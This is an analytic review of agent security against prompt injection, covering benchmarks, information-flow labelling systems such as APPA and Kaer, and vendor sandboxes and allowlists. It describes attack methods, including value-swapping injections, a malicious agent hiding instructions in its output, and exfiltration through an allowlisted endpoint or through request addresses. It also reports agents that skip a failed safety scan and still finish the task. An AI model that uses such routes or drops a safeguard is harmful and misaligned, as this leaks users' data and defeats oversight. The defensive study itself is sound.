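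AgentDojo comes without labels, so each research team must write its own. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), for example, rates AgentDojo's tools separately for sensitivity, integrity and privacy, while FIDES uses lists of permitted readers. Two isolated agents with different scores on the benchmark may therefore enforce different rules, and the stricter one will usually look worse.

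### What AgentDojo leaves out

AgentDojo's tasks are short, averaging 3.49 steps and 1.38 applications according to Li and colleagues. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left AgentDojo out of their tests of a newer labelling system partly for this reason. In a typical task the agent reads something, acts on it and finishes, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent could have kept working after its context became tainted.

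This could bias the results in either direction. In a longer job, a tainted context would block more of the later steps, so the agent would lose more from isolation. But an undefended agent that had to ask about every consequential action would also need many more approvals, which would strengthen Kolluri and colleagues' case. We can't tell from AgentDojo which effect is larger.

Li and colleagues point out that outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains instructions the agent should follow, so a defence can ignore every instruction in that text and lose almost nothing.

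Some of AgentDojo's scores are wrong. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found tasks in which the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill it has to pay. No agent can complete such a task under attack, however well it resists the injection. In another task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the scoring code requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. This is reasonable if the extra message does harm, but the code also penalises harmless ones.

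After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these problems, the completion rate of an undefended GPT-4o agent under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. The corrections matter most for comparisons made under attack, where the original scores make the undefended agent look less useful than it is and so understate how much usefulness is lost through isolation. They don't explain the losses measured without attacks. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives an agent that does nine tenths of a job the same score as one that does nothing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds this problem in four of the five benchmarks it reviews.

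Finally, current models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks so well that isolation can appear to have only drawbacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. No attack succeeded against either model, even without a defence. A strict allowlist of payees lowered the completion rate without attacks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The test found no benefit to offset this loss, but the attacks were too weak to show what the allowlist might prevent.

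The undefended models did perform worse under attack. Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks and Gemini completed 60%. Because the bills were overwritten, it is hard to tell whether the models gave up when they detected an attack or lacked the information they needed.

Small test sets make the problem worse. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), only one of 43 attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6-terra, so the differences between defences were statistically meaningless.

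Testing with weak attacks also makes less restrictive defences look safer than they are. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter in which a second model rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. With GPT-4o, the filter stopped every standard AgentDojo attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with a published 53.6% for CaMeL. But when they used disguised attacks and attacks adapted to the filter, 30% succeeded in the Slack setting.

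Seip and colleagues also found attacks that still work on newer models. They replaced a value the agent needed, such as a colleague's address, with a plausible false one. Against undefended agents, these attacks succeeded in 43.6% of cases with Qwen3.8-27B, counting a case as a success if any of three runs succeeded, and in 38.5% with a single run of GPT-5.6-Luna. In a separate test of ten difficult attacks of several kinds, Claude Opus 5 resisted them all. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an impostor whose email address resembled a colleague's.

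## Can blocked work be finished without reopening the channel?

When the program refuses a tool call, the agent can give up, ask the user for approval or look for another way to do the job. Another way would complete the task without interrupting the user, provided it doesn't simply evade the rule behind the refusal. Prudentia's planner has the rules in advance and so avoids some refusals, but this no longer works once untrusted text is in the context.

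### Detours that drop a safeguard

Agents left to get around a block on their own sometimes choose an unsafe workaround. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanning service is down, the agent may upload the report unscanned. This can happen without an injected instruction, and the user still gets the upload they asked for.

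Seven models attempted 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. When the safeguard was deliberately made to fail, the agent carried on without it in 41 of 249 runs. It did the same in another nine runs where the failures were random. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still finished the task, so a completion score would hide the problem.

Ma and colleagues' own system, ARGUS, allows an upload only if a valid scan exists for that version of the file, whichever tool the agent uses. After a refusal, ARGUS can also tell the agent what is missing and suggest permitted alternatives. They tested this with four models, making the first three calls to each safeguard fail. GPT-4o mini safely completed 25.7% of its tasks with blocking alone and 63.6% with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 77.8% to 100%. The other two models gained little or nothing, one because it was already nearly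 perfect with blocking alone. No safeguard was lost in 576 runs with either version, compared with 97 losses in 288 runs without a defence.

All versions of the agent had the same alternative tools, so the guidance only helped it find a safe route that already existed.

A plain explanation seems to help less. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked customer-service agents' tool calls against formal rules and compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Across five Qwen models, agents given the explanation later carried out 9.1% of refused actions properly, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. Task completion rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents without the checks completed 72.7% of tasks.

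Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search that makes a small change to a refused call and proves that the new version is allowed. A typical fix redirects a refund to the original payment method. They applied the search only to recorded refusals, after the runs had ended, and it repaired 88 of the 252 caused by a wrong argument. Most of the 1,613 refusals had other causes, such as a skipped step or missing customer consent, which changing an argument cannot fix.

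In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) measured a bigger benefit in 70 attack cases that they chose because the program had refused a call. With one model, MiniMax-M2.7, the agent went on to complete the user's task in 50% of cases with a refusal when it was told the reason, and in 32.5% when it got only a generic message. Some of the refused calls were presumably the attacker's, so part of this "recovery" is the agent returning to the user's task.

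Explanations also create a security risk. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that a refusal to open a salary record confirms that the record exists.

### Two checks on each call

An explanation doesn't help an agent that has no permitted route left. For instance, once Ana's agent has read the venue's email, nothing else it reads will make its context trusted again. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) to provide routes for such cases.

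APPA labels the context in the usual way, by trust and permitted readers. Each tool also has a contract that specifies the label its results will carry, the events it records when it succeeds, and the conditions a call must meet. These conditions can concern trust, recipients, or past events. For example, the agent may have to log a clearance before it sends a contract document, or may be allowed to send a certain announcement only once.

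The first check happens before the call. Let L be the current label of the context and d the label that the contract declares for the result. The program tests the conditions on trust and recipients against

L ⊔ d,

the label the context would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test scenario, a tool reads a confidential financial file and emails it to an outside lawyer. The context is still clean when the agent makes the call, so a check of L alone would let the email go. With d included, the program blocks the call before the tool reads anything, because the lawyer is not a permitted reader.

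A call that meets every condition can still make the label stricter. The agent then has to accept the restriction explicitly before the call runs, so it doesn't lose later options by accident.

The second check happens after the call and before the result enters the context, because a tool may return something its contract didn't declare. A result from a tool without a contract gets an "unknown" label. The agent can keep working with it until a later call depends on that label. The program then needs an approved procedure for working out the label, and refuses the call if there isn't one.

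### Four remedies

When a call fails the first check, the program searches the options that the developers have registered and reports those that would clear the obstacle:

- A missing prerequisite. The agent carries out the required step, such as logging the clearance, and tries again.
- Permission for one exact call. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, and the developers set limits on what each approver can allow. The permission works once, for the call exactly as the program displayed it, and leaves the label of the context unchanged. *Agent libOS* (2026) has a similar one-time release, tied to the sender, the destination and the content.
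- A trusted transformation. Approved code removes the sensitive part of the data, and the cleaned version gets a looser label. In one scenario, the agent emails the name of a new employee's onboarding buddy after a redaction tool has stripped out everything else in the personnel file.
- A disposable branch. A copy of the agent reads the untrusted data and returns only values in fixed fields. The program then discards everything else the copy read or wrote.

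Which remedy works depends on whether the context is already too restricted for the call. If it is, only a permission or a transformation will help. Logging a clearance can't make a secret file public, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading can't either, because labels only get stricter. A branch has to come earlier, in place of the read that would have tainted the context.

Each branch starts with the label of the context it was copied from. Otherwise, an agent that had read a secret could open a new branch and send the secret from there. Discarding a branch doesn't undo the actions taken in it, so an email sent from it stays sent and remains in the shared record of events.

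### A support ticket, step by step

Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that reads reports on a public website, updates an internal database and later refunds a customer. Anyone can write on the website. If the agent opened the page itself, its context would become untrusted and the program would block the database update. With APPA, the work goes like this:

1. The agent starts a branch and fixes the form of the answer in advance: a ticket number, a severity from a list and a component from a list.
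2. The branch opens the page, and only the branch's context becomes untrusted.
3. The branch fills in the three fields. The program checks that each value has the right form, passes the values to the main agent and discards the branch.
4. The main agent, whose context is still trusted, updates the database.
5. The agent tries to issue the refund. The program refuses and reports that a manager has to approve it.
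6. The manager approves that one refund, and the agent completes it.

The branch serves the same purpose as a quarantined model, but the agent creates it only when needed. *AgentSys* (2026) similarly uses short-lived workers, each of which reads one tool result and returns its output in a format set in advance.

An attacker who controls the page can still influence the three values. If the ticket number has up to four digits and the lists have 4 and 16 entries, the fields carry at most log₂(10,000 × 4 × 16) bits, or about 19. That is too few for an instruction to send the customer list somewhere, but enough to mark a trivial ticket as critical. *L3M* (2026) describes a tighter design for the same kind of job, in which an isolated reader picks one of three words.

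Step 4 therefore works only if the people who deploy the system declare in advance that values in these fields count as trusted. The form check can't make that decision. Without the declaration, the values would taint the main context and the database update would fail. *SPA* instead keeps every restriction on a form-checked answer, which is safer but leaves the agent still blocked. APPA's branch finishes the work by endorsing a few bits of untrusted data in advance, much as FIDES can do with a yes or no. If the branch has read secret data, letting more people see its answer is likewise a small declassification.

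### The loss on AgentThreatBench

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. The first was Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench*, whose 24 tasks cover poisoned memory, hijacked decisions and data exfiltration. Each agent attempted every task five times under each of two prompts. The standard prompt was neutral, while the "chaos" prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in the data, which made the attacks more dangerous than they usually are for current models.

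The counts below are out of 120 attempts. No attack succeeded against APPA.

| Model and prompt | Completed, undefended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Completed, APPA | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, standard | 100 | 17 | 83 | 14.2 |
| Luna, chaos | 102 | 60 | 84 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek, standard | 105 | 16 | 77 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek, chaos | 117 | 80 | 83 | 28.3 |
| Gemini, standard | 110 | 14 | 91 | 15.8 |
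| Gemini, chaos | 114 | 48 | 92 | 18.3 |

Most of APPA's failures were on tasks about poisoned memory, where it completed only 146 of 300 attempts. It completed 184 of 240 attempts at tasks about exfiltration and all 180 at tasks about hijacked decisions.

The scoring caused more than half of the failures. In three memory tasks, the agent usually gave a correct answer in fixed fields, but the scoring code checked for an exact phrase that the fields didn't contain. These tasks account for 14 or 15 failures in each row of the table. If those answers counted as correct and the undefended agent's score stayed the same, the loss under the standard prompt would shrink to two or three attempts for Luna, four or five for Gemini and 13 or 14 for DeepSeek. In another task, the user asks only for a customer's details, but the scoring code also requires the agent to close a ticket. That task accounts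 for 27 of APPA's 56 failures on exfiltration. In the protected memory tasks, an answer also counted only if the agent delivered it through a particular tool, which may have widened the gap a little more.

The loss of 14 to 28 points is therefore probably an overestimate of the useful work lost, though DeepSeek's loss would still be substantial.

### Company tasks with several steps

Kravchenko and colleagues built Bench-Corp, a benchmark of 20 scenarios set in a simulated company. Unlike most AgentDojo tasks, many of these scenarios require the agent to take further actions after reading restricted data. In one, the agent checks a confidential personnel file, logs a ticket and then emails a routine notice to the whole company. A conventional labelling system would block the notice, as it blocked Ana's message to Ben.

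Each agent attempted every scenario five times under both kinds of prompt, so the percentages are out of 200 attempts per model. "Open" means the policy did not restrict the agent. The two FIDES versions are described below.

| Agent | Luna: completed / attacks succeeded | DeepSeek: completed / attacks succeeded | Gemini: completed / attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 88.0% / 0% | 89.5% / 0% | 90.0% / 0% |
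| APPA, open | 90.5% / 33.0% | 90.0% / 35.5% | 92.5% / 30.0% |
| FIDES, labels and blocking | 38.5% / 32.0% | 39.5% / 34.5% | 43.5% / 28.5% |
| FIDES, with hiding as well | 37.0% / 32.5% | 41.5% / 33.0% | 44.5% / 28.0% |
| FIDES, open | 89.5% / 30.0% | 92.0% / 39.5% | 91.0% / 30.0% |

The restrictions lowered APPA's completion rate by at most 2.5 percentage points and stopped every attack. Kravchenko and colleagues ran two further tests with Luna to see how much of this depended on the remedies. Completion fell from 88.0% to 35.0% when the agent could not carry out the suggested remedies, and to 56.5% when it kept the remedies but had no branches. No attack succeeded in either test, so blocking alone was enough to stop the attacks, but most of the completed work depended on the remedies. The two losses overlap, so they can't be added together.

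Kravchenko and colleagues designed the scenarios to exercise APPA's mechanisms, so the developers have usually registered a good route past each obstacle. In a real company, someone would have to foresee the obstacle first. The result shows that labels and later work can coexist when the policy fits the job closely, but not how often a policy will fit that well.

### Is the comparison with FIDES fair?

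The table shows little about what the FIDES design could achieve, although FIDES looks both obstructive and unsafe in it. Kravchenko and colleagues set up the two versions themselves, using the FIDES features in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Their policies did not cover several rules that Bench-Corp tests, including exact recipients, required earlier steps, sending something only once, and approval by an outside authority.

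Some scenarios contain no attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to send a release announcement to two addresses, although the rules allow only one release. The scoring counts any forbidden effect as a successful attack, and a policy without a one-release rule can't prevent this one. The results for the open version of FIDES show this mismatch between policy and scoring. With Luna, blocking cut its completion rate from 89.5% to 38.5%, while the attack success rate rose slightly, from 30.0% to 32.0%, so the policy blocked many actions but mostly not the ones that caused forbidden effects.

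Results on AgentThreatBench are more mixed. With DeepSeek and the standard prompt, FIDES without hiding completed 87 of 120 attempts, ten more than APPA. The FIDES policy did not check the path from stored memory to the user, which helped with ordinary memory tasks. Under the chaos prompt, the same gap let through 103 of 150 memory attacks across the three models.

In a separate test of whether agents sent messages only to authorised recipients, the three protected agents each withheld all 30 unauthorised messages. APPA also delivered 24 of the 30 authorised messages, but both FIDES versions delivered none because their policies did not link each record to the people allowed to receive it.

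A fairer test would let FIDES's designers write policies for the same scenarios, with the same knowledge of the rules. Until that is done, comparing APPA with its open version is more informative than comparing it with FIDES.

### What APPA's guarantee assumes

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a model under an attacker's complete control can't get a call past an unmet condition on trust or recipients unless an approver has the power to allow it. The proof takes the contracts, the transformations and the limits on approvers as correct. A mistake in any of them can reopen an outbound channel:

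- If a contract labels a public comment field as trusted, the program will let an outsider's text trigger calls.
- If a redaction tool misses a home address, the address leaves under the looser label.
- If the approver is a second model, an attacker may deceive it. The limits set by the developers then determine how much harm a wrong approval can do.

The record of events can also be wrong. If a mail server sends a message but the confirmation gets lost, the program doesn't record the message as sent, and the agent may repeat an announcement that was meant to go out only once.

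No attack succeeded in 1,320 attempts across both benchmarks. If these attempts were independent, the true success rate would very probably be below about 0.2%. But they repeat only 44 task designs, and counting each design as a single trial raises that upper limit to about 7%. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue for later study, so it is unknown how much human attention the approvals require.

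### Replanning in a team of agents

In a team of agents, a failure report can be an attack. A central planner divides the work and needs the reason when an agent fails. If the planner reads the agent's own explanation, a malicious agent can claim that the only solution is to run a certain script. If the script is run, it sends the user's files to an outside address.

*Kaer* avoids this with its fixed list of 13 conditions, such as "endpoint access denied" or "input artifact absent". The failing agent can report one or more of 12 of them, so each failure report carries at most about 12 bits. The system reports the remaining condition, that an agent never answered. The planner leaves finished work unchanged and can repair the plan only with seven operations: it can run a subtask again, change its instructions, tools or agent, add or remove a subtask, or change which results a subtask receives.

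Mallick, Rose and colleagues, who built the system, also wrote a benchmark called Cintra because existing benchmarks seldom force an agent to replan. Each of its 14 tasks contains an obstacle that the user's request doesn't mention, such as a broken document reader or a figure that turns out to be on a website. They ran each task five times without an attacker. They then made the file-reading agent malicious and ran each of 164 combinations of task and attacker goal five times.

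| System | GPT-5.6-sol: completed / attacks succeeded | GPT-5.6-terra: completed / attacks succeeded | DeepSeek V4 Pro: completed / attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, undefended | 91.4% / 65.0% | 78.6% / 52.2% | 84.3% / 49.9% |
| ControlValve, rules fixed in advance | 54.3% / 30.2% | 34.3% / 19.6% | 54.3% / 21.3% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3% / 24.3% | 60.0% / 23.7% | 51.4% / 27.7% |
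| Kaer | 64.3% / 7.7% | 65.7% / 12.0% | 41.4% / 20.1% |

Kaer had the lowest attack success rate with every model, but its task completion rate was 13 to 43 percentage points lower than the undefended system's. With the two GPT models, it solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks and almost never solved the other six. In most of those six, an agent discovers something the planner needs, such as where the data is, but none of the 13 conditions can express it. A better planner won't fix this, because the information never reaches the planner.

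The restricted reports also don't protect the results that one agent passes to the next. In most of the remaining attacks, the malicious agent reported success and put an instruction in its output, which another agent read and followed. With GPT-5.6-sol, the attack with the data-sending script succeeded in 7% of trials against Kaer, 83% against Magentic-One, and 1% against ControlValve, which checks the instructions sent to each agent.

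A malicious agent can also use false failure reports to obtain data. It can keep claiming that an input is missing, and the planner may respond by giving it the results of other subtasks. The attacker still gets only data that the policies already allowed that agent to have, and the number of repairs is limited.

Mallick and colleagues then added a language model that checks each result reported as successful against the subtask's instructions. If it rejects the result, the planner again receives only fixed conditions. Against an attacker who always reported success, the check cut the attack success rate from about 13% to 3.2% with both GPT models and did not much change how much work was completed. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, completion rose from 29 to 38 of 70 attempts, because the check also caught honest mistakes that agents had reported as successes.

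## What do users lose in products that cut off the network or allow only reading?

The research systems described so far allow or block each tool call separately, usually based on what the agent has read. Commercial products mostly switch off whole functions or block the network for every task, whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted or private. Nobody has to label data, but the restriction also stops harmless jobs that a label check would allow. For example, an agent that can't send messages can't remind Ben about the projector, even before it has opened the venue's email.

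### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits many of the functions that contact the web or outside services. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that free accounts are included. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group with high security needs, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need the setting.

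The restrictions below come from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page that the company updated around the start of December 2026.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Search, with results that may be old, limited or missing |
| Images | No images from the web, and possibly none in ordinary answers | Upload images and generate new ones |
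| Deep research, which reads many sources and writes a report | Off | Ask ordinary questions |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off | Ask for advice and do the steps by hand |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access | Write and edit the code |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Analyse files uploaded by hand |
| Live connections to outside apps | Restricted on personal accounts, set by administrators in organisations | Depends on the account |

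ChatGPT can read stored copies of web pages without contacting the websites. The request stays within OpenAI's network, so private data added to a web address doesn't reach an attacker's site. The limit on images prevents the same leak through image addresses. OpenAI completely turns off any function for which it can't give a firm guarantee, which may be why deep research doesn't run on stored pages.

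Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so Codex may still be able to send data out after a user locks down ChatGPT.

The rules for apps have been less clear. In June, Lockdown Mode let personal accounts use connectors whose data OpenAI had already copied, but it blocked live access and every action that writes to an app, Help Net Security reported. This disabled ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features. Under the narrower December wording, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", but the wording doesn't list which actions do. Under the June rules, Ana could have ChatGPT draft the reminder to Ben but would have to send it herself.

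In organisations that use Lockdown Mode, administrators assign people to a restricted role and choose which apps, and which actions within each app, those people may use. The mode doesn't automatically disable any particular app. OpenAI left this choice to administrators because some critical work depends on apps. It advises them not to enable any action, even reading, in an app they don't trust, or writing to a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. It rates reading from trusted apps, and writing where only trusted people can see the change, as medium risks. An administrator who follows this advice might let an agent update an internal ticket but not comment on a public page.

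OpenAI warns that data could still leak in Lockdown Mode through apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of functions, or new attack techniques. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file or a stored page can also still make an answer wrong. For this reason, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the setting a band-aid. In June, OpenAI's FAQ still described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk", but the December version doesn't include that phrase.

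### Four degrees of restriction

Lockdown Mode combines stricter and looser restrictions, many of which coding agents also use. The examples below show roughly what each restriction still allows when used alone.

| Restriction | A job that survives | A job that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Charting the sales figures in an uploaded spreadsheet | Installing software that isn't already on the machine |
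| Stored copies only | Explaining how a well-documented tax rule works | Checking this morning's share price, or booking a flight |
| Allowlist | Installing a package from a listed public registry | Installing one from a supplier's unlisted site |
| Read-only connections | Finding a contract in the company's files and summarising it | Correcting the contract, or emailing the summary |

Users of products that cut off the network can recover some of the lost work if somebody knows in advance what the agent will need. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this arrangement in the cloud version of Codex. A setup script first runs with network access and installs the software the project depends on. The system then removes any passwords and keys the script needed, and the agent starts work offline. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, it cannot download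 it. A planner that fixes its steps in advance has a similar problem when the data differ from what it expected.

When an agent can read only stored copies of web pages, how much the user loses depends on how quickly the subject changes. A stored page about a programming language may be as good as the live one, while stored news or prices can be useless. Tasks that end with submitting a form, such as a booking or a purchase, fail even when the copy is recent, because the agent has no live site to submit the form to.

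With an **allowlist**, it is hard to know which sites to include. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that finding the right addresses may take "some trial and error", and offers a ready-made list of common sites for downloading software. Users can also limit the agent to the types of web request that normally only fetch data. The agent can then download a package but can't upload a file with a standard request. It can still send out private data by putting it in the address of a page it requests from a listed site, so the limit helps only if attackers can't see the requests that site receives.

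A listed address can also allow more than anyone intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers to function, so its allowlist included them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how an outside researcher exploited this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The program that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed this with a second check, which lets a request through only if it carries the key issued for that session. The company now assumes that listing a site gives the agent access to every function on it.

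Narrower entries reduce this risk. GitHub's allowlist for its coding agent can allow a single folder on a website, but the allowlist in the code editor Cursor matches whole domains, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. Cursor's *Security & Network* tells users to list the exact storage address that its agents use for screenshots and videos. A broader pattern would cover every customer's storage in that Amazon region, including an attacker's.

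**Read-only connections.** An agent that can only read can't delete a mailbox or damage a database. Anthropic says companies can therefore deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change live data. Codex has a similar mode, in which the agent can inspect a project and answer questions but needs approval to edit anything. Cowork offers intermediate options, letting users choose whether the agent can only read a folder, read and write in it, or read and write but not delete.

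But a read-only connection can still leak data to whoever runs the service at the other end, so the user has to trust them. For example, an injected instruction can make the agent put private data in its search terms, which go to that service. The agent can also use the connection to read secrets, which can then leave through another channel.

### Why Claude Code's sandbox asks fewer questions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer and can use its shell. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask permission before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Developers quickly tired of these requests, and in October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox for commands.

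Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits that the sandbox enforces using operating system features. A command can change files only in approved folders, normally the one the agent is working in. It can reach the network only through a program outside the sandbox, which connects to approved addresses and prompts the user about new ones. Both limits also apply to any script or program the command starts.

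The limits on network access and on writing files depend on each other. If the network were open, a hijacked agent could send out the keys to the user's other machines. If the agent could write anywhere, it could alter the files the sandbox relies on and give itself network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a job that used to prompt the developer 50 times would prompt them eight times.

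Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the error, edits the code and runs the test again, perhaps a dozen times. Without a sandbox, any command could delete files elsewhere on the machine or upload the project, so the developer has to check each one. The sandbox blocks both, so the agent can run the whole cycle alone and stops only when it needs something beyond the limits, such as a package from a new address. The restrictions reduce what the agent can do in total but let it do much more before it has to wait for a person. Kolluri and colleagues measured the same trade-off with labels, where a rule in code replaced some of the approvals.

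The 84% figure covers Anthropic's own staff, and programmers elsewhere may need outside services more or less often. It also counts questions and doesn't measure whether the agent finished more or fewer jobs.

According to Anthropic, the built-in sandbox restricts only the commands that Claude Code runs. Claude Code's file tools run outside it, and so do MCP servers, which connect an agent to other tools and data. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient for an agent that runs completely unattended, and recommends putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine. The company publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every address not on its list.

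Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. This is consistent with the 84% drop in permission prompts, since the prompts that disappeared were for work that could be done inside the sandbox. A job that depends on outside services still needs either a new rule or another prompt.

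The setup for Anthropic's stricter sandbox, which wraps the whole agent, gives an idea of the work involved. It starts with the network blocked and almost nowhere to write. Before the agent can do anything useful, the user has to list the project folder, the agent's own settings and temporary files, and the addresses of the model and, for most users, the login service. A private package registry or a cloud database would each need a further entry. (This upkeep is a cost in its own right.)

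Some programmers want a shell mostly for work that the limits block. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a Cursor user, sergey-ltk, complained that Cursor's similar sandbox confused the model with failures and always ended in a request for approval. The user wanted the agent to operate Amazon's cloud services and run integration tests, which check how a program works with other systems. Cursor replied that agents also use the shell for ordinary file work, where the sandbox limits the damage from a mistake. Both points can be true, so the sandbox's value depends on how much of each kind of work the agent does.

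Stronger isolation has caused other losses. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't use Cowork at all, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

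### Network defaults in coding agents

Most of the main coding agents now restrict network access by default, but the strictness varies, even between two versions of one product.

| Agent | Where it runs | Default network access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with the command sandbox on | User's computer | Blocked, with a question for each new address |
| Claude Code, cloud sessions | Anthropic's servers | Allowlist |
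| Codex, local | User's computer | Off for commands, stored copies for web search |
| Codex, cloud | OpenAI's servers | On during setup, then off |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's servers | Allowlist of software sources |
| Cursor, local commands in the sandbox | User's computer | Allowlist of software sources |
| Cursor, cloud agents | Cursor's servers | Unrestricted |

When Codex runs on a user's computer, it can edit files and run commands in the project without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. Its web search reads from an index of stored results unless the user asks for live pages or gives the agent full access to the computer, which makes live search the default.

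GitHub's Copilot agent can reach the main public sources of software packages without further setup. If the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so the developer knows why a step failed and can add the address. Since April 2026, an organisation can set the firewall and the allowlist for all its repositories at once, although GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) shows that they are still set separately for each repository by default. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell, not MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub acknowledges that a sophisticated attack may get around it.

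When Cursor introduced a sandbox for its local agent in version 2.0 of the editor, commands inside it had no network access, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*. They can now reach a built-in list of software sources. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside. Under the setting Cursor has recommended since May 2026, a language model called a classifier decides whether to allow this, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. This lets the agent do work that a fixed rule would block, but a mistake by the classifier can let data out.

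The cloud version of Cursor has the weakest default in the table. Its agents run every command without asking, on separate machines with full internet access. The separate machine protects the files on the user's own computer, but the agent still has a copy of the user's code, and Cursor warns that an injected instruction could make the agent upload it. Users can switch to an allowlist, and forgetting an entry may then disable only part of the service. For example, if they leave out the storage address for screenshots and videos, those uploads fail but the agent keeps working.

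### What the vendors have measured

Published figures on these restrictions cover interruptions and blocked actions. In February 2026, Cursor described how it built its local sandbox to reduce interruptions and reported that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The result is similar to Anthropic's 84% reduction in permission prompts, but the two percentages aren't comparable because an agent can also stop for other reasons.

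OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown in an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. The sandbox had its default limits, which blocked network access and allowed writing only in the project.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Needed to go outside it | 720 |
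| Of those, approved by a second model | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

About 93% of the actions needed neither the network nor any other access outside the limits. The remaining 7% works out to a request about once every 14 actions, which is a lot for an agent that works for hours. If a person had to answer each one, the agent would spend much of its time waiting. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as a large loss of productivity and note that many of the requests are for mundane network calls or simple scripts.

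The snapshot also gives a rough idea of what users would lose in a sandbox without exceptions. The sandbox would have blocked all 720 actions, including the 713 that the reviewing model rated acceptable. Far fewer tasks might have failed, because some actions would belong to the same task and the agent might have found another way. The number could still be high if one missing package stops a whole project. The snapshot doesn't count tasks, and the ratios vary with the kind of work and the settings.

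Approving the 713 actions also carries a risk, because each approved network call opens an outbound channel and a model decides which calls to approve. In OpenAI's tests, this reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. But people and automated attackers have found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI doesn't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

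In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode contain at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, which suggests how obstructive badly fitting rules can be. However, they don't describe those customers' rules, and the 40% share of actions can't be compared directly with the 7% share of chats.

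None of these accounts compares the same tasks with the network on and off, so they have no equivalent of AgentDojo's completion rates. OpenAI's pages on Lockdown Mode and GitHub's pages on its firewall describe what the restrictions block but give no figures for how they affect users' work.

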